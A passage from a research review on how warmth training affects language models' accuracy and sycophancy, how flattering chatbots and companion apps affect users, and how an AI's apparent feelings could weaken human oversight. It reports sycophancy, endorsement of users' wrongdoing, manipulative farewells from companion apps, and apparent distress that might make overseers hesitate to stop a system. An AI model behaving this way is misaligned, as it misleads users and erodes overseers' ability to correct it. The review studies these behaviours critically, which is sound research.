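A text that is equally likely after both openings scores 0, and one that is twice as likely after the warm opening scores about 0.69. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, found that the score matched people's judgements of which of two replies was more empathic in only 31% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-4o as a judge. Empathy is not the same as warmth, but the score would still be weak evidence of warmth on its own. Ibrahim and colleagues also had people rate the replies, and they rated the fine-tuned models' replies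 as warmer.

### More errors, especially with sad users

The models answered four sets of questions. TriviaQA tests general knowledge, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and Disinfo covers conspiracy theories. MedQA contains medical exam questions, which the researchers reworded, for example by changing "a 15-year-old boy" to "my brother". They used all 125 Disinfo questions and 500 from each of the other sets. GPT-4o marked the answers, and its marks matched those of two human markers on 90% and 86% of a sample.

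The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the question set. Training for warmth raised them by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.4 points. A summary by the Oxford Internet Institute, also called *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives the example of the claim that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models' answers label the claim a hoax, but a warm model's answer included the phrase "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

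The researchers then added a sentence about the user. When the user expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals'. When the user expressed admiration for the model, the gap was 5.2 points. Anger and happiness made no clear difference.

When the user stated a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London", the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the original models'. Sycophancy explains only part of this gap, because warm models also made more errors when the user stated no belief. That gap was 7.6 points in the 2025 analysis, so the false belief added about 3.4 points.

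The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than most of these averages. The 2025 version lists the results for each model, averaged over the four question sets. The table shows how many percentage points warm training added to the error rate:

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
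| Llama-3.1 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

The abstract's range therefore overstates the typical gap. Only about a third of the 90 combinations of model and wording had gaps of at least 10 points, and nearly all of those came from Qwen and Mistral-Small. GPT-4o, the strongest of the five models, stayed below 10 points throughout. Sadness widened the gap for three models but narrowed it for Mistral-Small and GPT-4o, so the average of 11.9 is a poor prediction for any particular model.

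### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at everything, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models on MMLU, which covers general knowledge and reasoning, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Scores barely changed, except that the smaller Llama lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. These results rule out a broad loss of ability in four of the five models. They don't show that a warm model will use its knowledge in conversation, because a multiple-choice question gives it little room to be warm.

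Reply length explains very little of the warm models' higher error rate. Their replies averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the original models, and each extra 100 characters was associated with an error rate 0.32 points lower. The 143-character difference would therefore account for about half a point. After the researchers adjusted for length, warm training still added 7.0 points to the error rate.

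In the most important control, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in the training conversations to be cold, then fine-tuned Qwen, the larger Llama and GPT-4o on the result. Depending on the condition, these cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. So fine-tuning on these conversations does not always harm accuracy. But the cold replies were also more concise and direct, which may have helped the models and hidden some damage from the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the original replies would have been a better control.

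Finally, the researchers instructed three models to be warm without retraining them. In the 2025 results, Qwen's accuracy fell by 4 points on plain questions and by 9 when the user stated a false belief. The larger Llama gained 4 points on plain questions but lost almost 4 when a sad user stated a false belief. Instructing a model to be warm can therefore reduce its accuracy, but less consistently than training it to be warm.

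These controls leave one difference in scoring. The researchers excluded refusals on every question set except Disinfo, and some original models refused more often than their warm versions. The larger Llama refused 633 of 14,000 MedQA prompts before warm training and only 50 after it. If the prompts it originally refused were the hardest ones, its original error rate would look too low. But they made up less than 5% of the prompts, so this could explain only a small part of the gap in error rates.

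### Warmth, agreement or unsuitable data

Shi and colleagues added the missing control in October 2026. They built a larger version of the ShareGPT data, with 15,870 conversations, and fine-tuned three small models on either ChatGPT's original replies or warm rewrites of them. They also made two versions of a set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. Every reply was warm in the first version, while the tone in the second depended on the task: direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, firm with users who wanted agreement, and warm for emotional support.

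The table shows the average change in score relative to the untrained models, in percentage points. MASK measures whether a model under pressure contradicts the answers it gives without pressure.

| Test | ShareGPT, original replies | ShareGPT, warm replies | Matched data, warm replies | Matched data, tone fitted to the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −7.0 | −6.7 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA | −7.0 | −5.7 | −0.7 | −2.3 |
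| MedQA | −5.0 | −5.3 | 0.0 | −3.3 |
| Honesty (MASK) | −3.3 | +5.0 | −15.0 | +2.0 |

Training on ChatGPT's original replies lowered accuracy on the three knowledge tests about as much as training on the warm ones. Training on warm replies hardly lowered accuracy when the training examples resembled the tests. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem is a mismatch between the training data and the task.

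This is a serious objection to the Oxford results for small models. It is weaker for large ones, because all three of Shi's models have about eight billion parameters, and Ibrahim and colleagues also found some general damage at that size. They trained on about a tenth as many conversations as Shi, and their larger models stayed accurate when the replies were cold. The matched examples also came from the training portions of many of the same datasets as the tests, so the models had in effect been trained for the tests.

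The mismatch does not explain all of Shi's own results either. On the matched data, the models that were always warm scored 17 points lower for honesty than the ones with a fitted tone, although both had trained on the same user messages. Tone also affected accuracy without any training. As instructions to GPT-4o-mini became warmer, its score on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to 84.6%. Its TriviaQA score fell from 73.2% to 62.0% under the Oxford researchers' instructions, though the marking may have counted some correct paraphrases as wrong. With the same instructions, the smaller Llama's mathematics score rose from 39.0% to 64.6%. Warmth can therefore cause errors, but the size and direction of its effect depend on the model and the task.

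Shi and colleagues did not find that emotional language reduced accuracy much more in warm models than in the originals. When they added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to TriviaQA questions, the smaller Llama's accuracy fell by 4 points without warm training and 5 points with it. DeepSeek-R1's fell by 4 points without it and 1 point with it. Their tests could reveal little about whether warm training increases sycophancy, because the original models already sided with the user on more than 93% of the opinion questions, leaving little room for an increase.

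A narrower explanation is that training a model to be warm also teaches it to agree with users. GPT-4o was instructed to validate feelings, not beliefs, but a model trained on the results might not learn the distinction. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the association between warmth and agreement may come from human writing, since people tell white lies to protect their relationships. User ratings may strengthen it. When explaining why a 2025 update had made GPT-4o too flattering, OpenAI said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. The association may also exist before any fine-tuning for warmth, since adding the "loving" vector was enough to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 more sycophantic.

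A tendency to agree with users better explains the extra 3.4 points of error when users state a false belief than it explains the errors on plain questions, where users state no belief. Some of the errors on plain questions may come from fine-tuning, and some from a chatty style that presents a conspiracy theory as an intriguing mystery.

*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) tested whether different training data could separate warmth from compliance. The researchers rewrote conversations so that the users were blunt and sceptical while the replies stayed warm and calming. Four small models trained on these conversations scored higher for warmth than the original models and resisted harmful requests better. They also resisted better than models trained on ordinary warm replies. This is good evidence that a model can learn to be warm without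 learning to comply, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers detected refusals partly by phrases such as "I'm sorry", which a warm reply may contain without refusing. They also tested safety instead of factual accuracy, and scores on MMLU fell by 1.5 to 3.9 points.

### Tests on models from 2026

None of these studies fine-tuned a leading 2026 model for warmth. But Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested how eight models current in September balance honesty with kindness. Another model played a user who pressed for a particular answer over five messages. In one example, a frustrated team leader wants to accuse a colleague of missing a deadline on purpose. A good reply acknowledges the frustration and says that a missed deadline does not prove intent.

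An automated judge scored 390 such conversations for sycophancy and another 110 for failure to acknowledge the user's experience properly. With an ordinary prompt, the eight models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the 390, and seven of them rarely failed to acknowledge the user's experience properly. These rates are higher than users would normally see, because the researchers built difficult scenarios and preferred ones that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, had failed. Almost all the sycophancy appeared after the first reply, so a test with single questions would have missed most of it.

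Pulipaka and colleagues then changed the instructions. One new prompt stressed accuracy, while another, which they tried on four models, asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. The results for two of the models show the difference:

| Model and prompt | Sycophantic | Fails to acknowledge the user properly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy only | 7.4% | 41.8% |
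| Gemini 3.8 Flash, both | 24.9% | at most 1.8% |
| GPT-6-Astra, ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6-Astra, accuracy only | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6-Astra, both | 8.2% | at most 1.8% |

Prompting the models for accuracy alone made them more honest but often cold. Prompting for both accuracy and warmth cut sycophancy by roughly half or more in all four models without making them colder. The accuracy-only prompt still produced the least sycophancy, so some trade-off remained. The researchers wrote the combined prompt to do well on their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

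Developers' own reports are mixed. In December 2025 Anthropic tested whether its models could change course in old conversations in which an earlier model might have been sycophantic. Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had trained to push back more, changed course 37% of the time, and Opus 4.5 only 10%. Anthropic attributed these results to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy, and said that Haiku's pushback could feel excessive. But Opus 4.5 did very well on another sycophancy test, so the trade-off may look larger in some tests than in others. OpenAI reported "no rise in sycophancy" in internal tests after it made GPT-5 friendlier, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*. OpenAI called those changes subtle, so they may have been much smaller than those in the Oxford experiment.

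### Training a model to correct people warmly

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two remedies, which they did not test. Developers could train on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, or reward warmth and accuracy together. The way they combine the two rewards matters. Suppose accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, warmth runs from 0 to 1, and the developer values warmth highly:

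reward = accuracy + 2 × warmth

A friendly wrong answer with a warmth of 0.9 earns 1.8, while a curt correction with a warmth of 0.2 earns 1.4. A friendly correction earns most, at 2.8, but a model that seldom produces one may drift towards friendly mistakes. The developer can prevent this by rewarding warmth only when the answer is correct:

reward = accuracy × (1 + 2 × warmth)

The friendly wrong answer now gets no reward, and the other two rewards stay the same. This change works only if the grader can recognise the mistake, which is much easier in an answer about a capital city than in advice about a marriage.

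As expected, rewarding a model for empathy but not for correctness can make it less accurate. Shi and colleagues trained one small model in roughly this way, with extra rewards for length and general quality. It became more empathic, but its factual recall and honesty got worse. They ran the training only once, so the result is preliminary.

Anthropic has directly trained models on how they respond to disagreement. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude was sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of all conversations seeking personal guidance. Users also pushed back more often in relationship conversations. For training, the researchers built artificial scenarios with the same kinds of pressure, had the model write two replies to each, and used another copy of Claude to grade the replies against Anthropic's written principles.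 Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship conversations, and it improved on other topics too. Anthropic changed many things between the two models and does not claim that this training caused the improvement. It also did not report whether Opus 4.7 remained as warm.

Fitting the tone to the task is the best-tested training method so far, but its benefits are uneven. In Shi's experiment, it protected honesty much better than constant warmth, but MedQA scores fell slightly. It also made the smaller Llama somewhat less sycophantic, though the model still sided with the user on about 90% of opinion questions. The method leaves part of the problem unsolved, because the model learned to be firm with users who wanted agreement rather than to correct them warmly.

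Researchers could test this directly by training three copies of one large model on conversations in which the user is wrong. One copy would learn from warm corrections, another from blunt ones, and a third from the original replies. They would then give all three the Oxford questions from sad users with false beliefs, and ask people to rate the warmth of each reply. If the copy trained on warm corrections were as accurate as the blunt one, developers could stop assuming that a kind chatbot has to be less accurate.

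## Flattery, attachment and the user's judgement

A chatbot that seems kind can affect its users in three ways, and each takes a different kind of experiment to detect. First, it may give worse advice, such as telling a man dismissed from his job that his furious email is fair when it is not. Second, he may believe sound advice more readily than he would if the same advice were phrased less kindly. Third, he may return to the chatbot every evening although the conversations leave him no better off.

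### Advice that takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often 11 language models approve of what users have done. Earlier tests of sycophancy mostly checked whether a model agrees with a false statement. But a model can also flatter users while contradicting them, as when a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model answers "You did what's right for you".

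The researchers collected 11,587 queries of three kinds and had another model classify the replies:

endorsement rate = approving replies / (approving replies + replies that withhold approval)

The models approved "49% more often" than people did, averaged over everyday advice and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. The figure appears to mean percentage points, because the human approval rate for the Reddit posts was zero, which makes a ratio impossible. The researchers had picked 2,000 posts in which the forum's voters had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models approved in 51% of those cases. On 3,027 requests for everyday advice, people approved 39% of the time and the models' rate was 48 points higher. The models also approved of 47% of the actions in 6,560 statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal behaviour.

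The formula leaves out replies that took no clear side. On everyday advice, the typical model took a side on 885 of the 3,027 requests, so these rates describe a minority of its answers. Some of the models were older, such as GPT-4o, but the September tests by Pulipaka and colleagues show that newer models still flatter users who press them.

This kind of flattery is easy to miss because it often sounds neutral. Stanford (2026) gives the example of a user who had pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model called this unconventional but attributed it to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

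### Friends who flatter

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University pointed out that friends flatter too in a letter to *Science* in July, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. According to *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Meng argued that highly rated online comments and expert answers may not reflect how people respond to each other in ordinary life. Someone who hears about a friend's quarrel may well take the friend's side. If so, a flattering chatbot might be no worse than the friend it replaces.

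In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues accept that no single human standard is right, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They chose strangers with no stake in the conflict as their standard because many users regard AI as objective, and they got similar results using the judgements of online crowdworkers. They say it is still an open question how close friends would compare, since friends have a reputation to protect and have to live with the consequences of their advice.

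Meng's objection weakens the claim that models flatter more than people do. It does not affect the evidence about how flattery affects people, because that evidence comes from comparing two kinds of reply. If friends flatter as much as chatbots, their advice may be harmful in the same way.

### Being right and making amends

Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments, meaning that they published their plans in advance, with 2,405 American participants. In two of them, participants imagined that they had behaved badly in one of four dilemmas from the Reddit forum, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own past with a flattering or a critical model, over eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower the flattered group scored than the criticised group, in points on a seven-point scale:

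| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled AI or human | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The live chat was the closest to ordinary use and had the smallest effects. Flattered participants rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. Willingness to make amends is a stated intention, and the researchers did not check whether participants later apologised. They did analyse letters that participants wrote to the other person. Among those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Writing a letter for a study takes little effort, but it is closer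 to a real apology than a rating on a scale is.

The lack of a neutral group is a more serious weakness, because the experiments cannot separate two possible effects: flattery may have made people surer of themselves, or criticism may have made them less sure. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often took "neutral" replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by a team that includes Cheng, reports an extra study in which 1,099 people discussed a conflict with a flattering or a neutral model. After one conversation, the flattered group did not blame the other person more or consider their perspective less than the neutral group did. The questions differed from those in the *Science* study, but the result suggests that criticism accounts for part of the gap there.

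It is also unclear whether the flattered participants in the live chat made worse judgements. In the imagined dilemmas, outsiders had already judged the person to be in the wrong, so refusing to apologise was probably a mistake. No outsider had judged the real conflicts, so some of those participants may have been right, and a critical model may have led them to apologise for something they had not done.

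### Flattering advice compared with none

People who consult a flattering chatbot might otherwise have consulted nobody. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared these two situations using about 1,500 Americans and 30 decisions, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger or how to invest a sum of money. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first chatted for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to make them feel confident about their leaning.

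The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning. To see whether it pushed people further the way they were already going, the researchers measured a gap:

gap = average choice of people leaning up − average choice of people leaning down

Suppose that without a chat, people who lean towards generosity send the stranger $2.00 on average and the others send $0.80. This $1.20 gap should grow if the chatbot reinforces what each group already wants to do. In the experiment, the chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how much people's choices vary), although 82% of the 249 researchers who made predictions expected the gap to widen. The more flattering version narrowed the gap less, but did not clearly widen it compared with no chat.

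Conlon and Schwardmann think that users learn something from the chatbot and allow for its flattery. Their evidence fits this explanation. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, and the gap narrowed more in conversations where the chatbot raised more opposing arguments. On tasks that depend on taste or values, a narrower gap is not necessarily an improvement, because both groups may have moved away from what they care about. Most of the decisions involved real money, so the experiment avoids the problem of self-reports.

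These results and those of Cheng and colleagues can both be right, because a flattering adviser may be better than none and still worse than a candid one. The subject also matters. A chatbot asked how to invest a sum has all the rules of the task and can point out what the user has overlooked. If the user asks about a quarrel instead, the chatbot has only their account, and what they have overlooked is probably the other person's side. None of the 30 tasks involved a personal conflict, so the results are little reassurance about the dismissed man and his manager.

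### Warm wording and trust in the same advice

To test whether kindness makes people trust the same advice more, researchers have to change the wording and keep the advice. Cheng and colleagues did this in the experiment with 804 people, writing approving and disapproving replies in both a warm, human-like style and a neutral, machine-like one. With the content fixed, the warm style had no significant effect on how right participants felt, their willingness to make amends, how good they thought the reply was, or whether they would return. The only detectable difference was that flattery raised trust in the adviser's integrity less when the reply was warm.

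This is good evidence that a friendly style has little effect by itself in a single written reply. But fine-tuning a model for warmth can change what it tells people as well as how it sounds, so a developer who makes a chatbot friendlier may damage users' judgement through worse advice.

In the experiment with 801 people, participants read identical replies labelled as written by a person or by an AI. They rated a reply higher on quality and trust when they thought a person had written it, and their trust in the writer's integrity was 1.09 points higher out of seven. But the flattery shifted their judgements about as much under either label, so people who distrust AI advice can apparently still be swayed by it. Participants who thought the adviser was objective were swayed more, which is a reason to worry about flattery in neutral, academic language.

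Flattered participants also trusted the model more and were about 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Because the advice had changed, this is a different effect from trusting the same advice more. But people do not accept everything they are told. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few participants adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons.

Whether people want more flattery seems to depend on the topic. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled models, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best rather than that its advice was the most useful. But in the study of economic decisions, participants found the extra-flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

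### Four weeks with a friendlier model

To study continued use, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed people for longer than one conversation in two trials with 3,534 British adults. They worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, and reported the results in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They used steering, the method Anthropic applied to emotions, to make Llama-3.1-70B more or less relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking model jokes, talks about "its" feelings and experiences, and acts as if it were invested in the user. The researchers made five versions, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (no steering) to +1 (the most relationship-seeking).

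In the longer trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later. Within each trial, the researchers randomly assigned the version, the topic (emotional or political) and whether the model had a memory of earlier conversations. They did not randomly assign people to the trials, so direct comparisons between the trials are less reliable.

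The table shows how the relationship-seeking versions differed from the cold ones in the four-week trial, in points on scales from 0 to 100:

| What participants rated | Difference |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the model and connected to it | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over ("separation distress") | +6.0 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
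| Reliance on the model, including acting on its advice | +2.7 |
| Helpfulness of the conversations | +0.2 |

Participants thus became more attached to the friendlier versions without finding them more helpful. Their mood was slightly better after conversations with those versions, but this advantage shrank over the month. Kirk and colleagues also measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing, and found that the friendlier versions made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. For emotional health, the estimate was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way. That is good evidence against either a sizeable benefit or a sizeable harm to the average user within a month.

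The appeal of the friendlier versions faded as attachment grew. They were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Separation distress rose over the four weeks, more steeply for the friendlier versions. Kirk and colleagues compare this to research on addiction, in which people can want something more while liking it less. However, most of the rise in distress came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model, so it may partly reflect the sadness people often feel when something ends, even something that was good for them.

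The researchers also sorted participants by whether their liking and their wanting went up or down, and 23% wanted the model more while liking it less. That is close to the 25% expected if both trends were random, so the difference between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern.

Making the model friendlier did not always increase attachment. Most of the effects peaked at a relationship-seeking strength of +0.5, and the most relationship-seeking version put some people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 behaved like their model at about +0.3, which is uncomfortably close to the peak.

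The friendlier versions also changed what people believed about AI in general. After four weeks, participants who had used them rated AI 11.0 points higher on whether it seems conscious, and 4.9 points higher on whether it really is conscious and can feel. Most still thought it is not. In the single-session trial, the difference on whether AI really is conscious was only 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. These shifts are evidence of how a model's manner influences people, not of whether any model has subjective experience.

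The trial is weak evidence about whether people would trust the same advice more, because steering the model also changed its advice. The model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at a steering strength of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, both slightly outside the range used with participants. Participants may therefore have relied more on the advice because it was more agreeable rather than because they trusted the model more.

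### Self-reports and short trials

Separation distress was measured with one statement about feeling sad that the week's conversations had finished. Somebody who enjoyed a paid study might agree with it without being attached to the model. Kirk and colleagues therefore added a test of behaviour. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. Their separation distress averaged 66 points, compared with 36 for the others, so the statement does predict who says goodbye. But on average, participants were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to the friendlier versions than to the cold ones, partly because many also said goodbye to the coldest version. The behavioural evidence that friendliness causes attachment is therefore weaker than the questionnaire evidence.

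Other trials have produced similar self-reports. In Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, 89 people used a commercial chatbot for emotional and social purposes over five weeks, while 60 others carried on as usual. Attachment rose by 33 percentage points among the 89. However, the instructions suggested trying to build a friendship with the chatbot, and about a quarter of those who began the study dropped out. The study adds little to the much larger British trial, except that it used products people could buy.

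All these trials were short, so it is hard to say whether the effects would grow or fade. The best additional evidence comes from the three-week trial in which Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering model, a neutral one, a challenging one or no AI. Those with a model had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. The researchers chose topics on which flattery could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

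At the end, the flattered group was less satisfied with its real social life than the neutral group, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, though its members spent as much time with other people as before. The neutral group felt better understood by people than by the model by 0.56 points, but in the flattered group the gap was only 0.13. Flattered users were also nearly as inclined to ask the model for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They did not become more intellectually humble or feel better understood by the people around them, although research on human support might suggest they would.

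These differences are small, and three weeks of data cannot show the effects of years of use. Short trials may exaggerate the appeal of a friendly model, which faded in the British study, and underestimate attachment, which was still growing. They may also miss users gradually coming to think that friends aren't worth asking, even though a friend who knows both sides of a quarrel can correct a flattering chatbot.

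### When users try to leave

Companion apps such as Replika sell an AI friend or partner, and many earn more when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when a user says goodbye. Between 11% and 23% of conversations contained a farewell, depending on the dataset, and the share was higher in long conversations.

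The researchers tested six popular apps with 200 farewells each. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then sent a stock message such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people independently judged whether the app's reply was emotionally manipulative, for example because it made the user feel guilty or hinted that they would miss something by leaving. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing, gave no manipulative replies. The conversations were very short and the user was simulated, so the rates for long-standing users could be higher or lower.

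De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with an AI companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Jessie gave one of six replies, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Extra seconds in the chat | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
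|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Wants "to say one more thing" | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

All five appeals kept people longer than the neutral farewell. This is the most direct evidence of continued use without benefit, because the researchers recorded what people did. Curiosity explained the extra messages when Jessie hinted at something more to say, and anger explained some of the replies to the other appeals. Enjoyment did not explain the extra messages. Three quarters of the people who wrote back repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. One offered to come back after eight in the evening.

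However, even the most successful appeal added less than a minute and a half on average, and the researchers had scripted the goodbye. The experiment shows that an app can delay someone's departure, but not that it can make them dependent. Hinting that there was more to say worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it did not rely on attachment.

Users may protect themselves if they notice the manipulation. In a 2026 talk, also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas reported that people who perceive a manipulative intent are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity. But people most resent the needy and forceful appeals. The hint kept users chatting longest and made them no more inclined to quit than the neutral farewell did, so a company that relied on complaints to find manipulative messages would probably leave the hint in place.

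## Overseeing a system that seems to feel

An AI system that sounds kind or frightened could slow the response of the people whose job is to notice when it is failing and to stop it. They may be reviewers who check its answers, operators with a stop button or managers who can withdraw the product. Their delay matters more than the time a user loses by lingering on a companion app. Affective capabilities could also help overseers, for example by pointing a reviewer to conversations in which somebody is distressed.

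### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and argue that a person can do this only if four conditions hold. Suppose a housing association uses a chatbot to agree repayment plans with tenants behind on their rent, and a supervisor oversees it.

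She needs *causal power*, the ability to change the system's behaviour or its effects. She has it if she can pause the chatbot or cancel a plan. If her stop button is broken, or nobody acts on her reports, she has only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.

She also needs *epistemic access*, which means knowing enough to recognise a risk and to tell which action would reduce it. Her knowledge can have gaps as long as she can still do both.

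*Self-control* means that the overseer can decide on an action and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can take this away, and so can a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander. A reflex still counts as self-controlled, such as when an operator slams a stop button just before a factory robot hits somebody.

Finally, she needs *fitting intentions*: she must want to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other interests, such as the tenants'. A supervisor who gets a bonus for every plan the chatbot agrees may meet the other three conditions and still let bad plans through.

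According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. An employer that gives a supervisor a broken stop button therefore cannot fairly blame her for the outcome. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports a related result from an oversight experiment involving a drone crash. Compared with participants who had a meaningful choice, those without one felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. This is direct evidence about people in an overseer's role, but it concerns their sense of responsibility, and the drone did not appeal to their emotions.

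*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds on these conditions in a framework for organisations. They describe oversight as a deliberate activity, so an organisation has to assign it to somebody, and they divide it into at least three layers. The supervisor works in the real-time layer, where people correct individual outputs. In the systemic layer, developers look for patterns over days or weeks and may retrain the system. In the compliance layer, officers enforce laws and contracts.

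In each layer, people monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. Monitoring can fail because relevant information is missing, or because the overseer does not notice it or misinterprets it. To intervene, she must be able and willing to act, and the action must be feasible. Gaube and colleagues count economic costs and reputational damage as part of feasibility. A company that can withdraw a model within minutes may therefore still find withdrawal infeasible, because users' affection for the model would make the financial or reputational damage too great.

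### How affective capability could change them

Affective capability could help most with epistemic access. If the chatbot holds 2,000 conversations a day, the supervisor cannot read them all, but software could show her those in which a tenant seems upset. Emotion recognition makes many mistakes, so she would also need to read a random sample. Otherwise she would miss the tenants who were too ashamed to complain. Readings of a model's internal states could similarly direct her attention.

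A warm style could also weaken her epistemic access. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which users mistook ChatGPT's fluent style for a sign of accuracy. If supervisors also mistake kindness for a sign of accuracy, one who skims a considerate message may not notice that it commits the tenant to payments he cannot afford. This is an inference from research on ordinary users, and a trained supervisor with a checklist might do better.

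The supervisor's causal power changes least, because a friendly chatbot can have the same stop button as a curt one. Displayed empathy could even make it easier for her to intervene, if the chatbot prepares an anxious tenant to talk to a human. But she would lose some of that power if tenants who had grown fond of the chatbot persuaded her managers to overrule her.

Emotion can help or harm a supervisor's self-control and intentions. Seeing a tenant's distress may remind her why her job matters. If the chatbot seems distressed, she may hesitate or begin to think she should protect it. Sterz and colleagues warn about role conflicts, such as when a hiring manager must both choose the best candidates and correct unfairness in the software that ranks them. A supervisor who comes to see the chatbot as a colleague could face a similar conflict between loyalty to it and her duty to oversee it.

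### Switching off a robot that objects

Researchers have tested this kind of hesitation with robots. *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) reports results from 38 of its 49 participants. Each participant played Mastermind, a colour-guessing game, for eight minutes with iCat, a 38-centimetre robot that can move its eyebrows, eyelids and mouth. The robot gave either good or poor suggestions, and was either polite or pushy about them.

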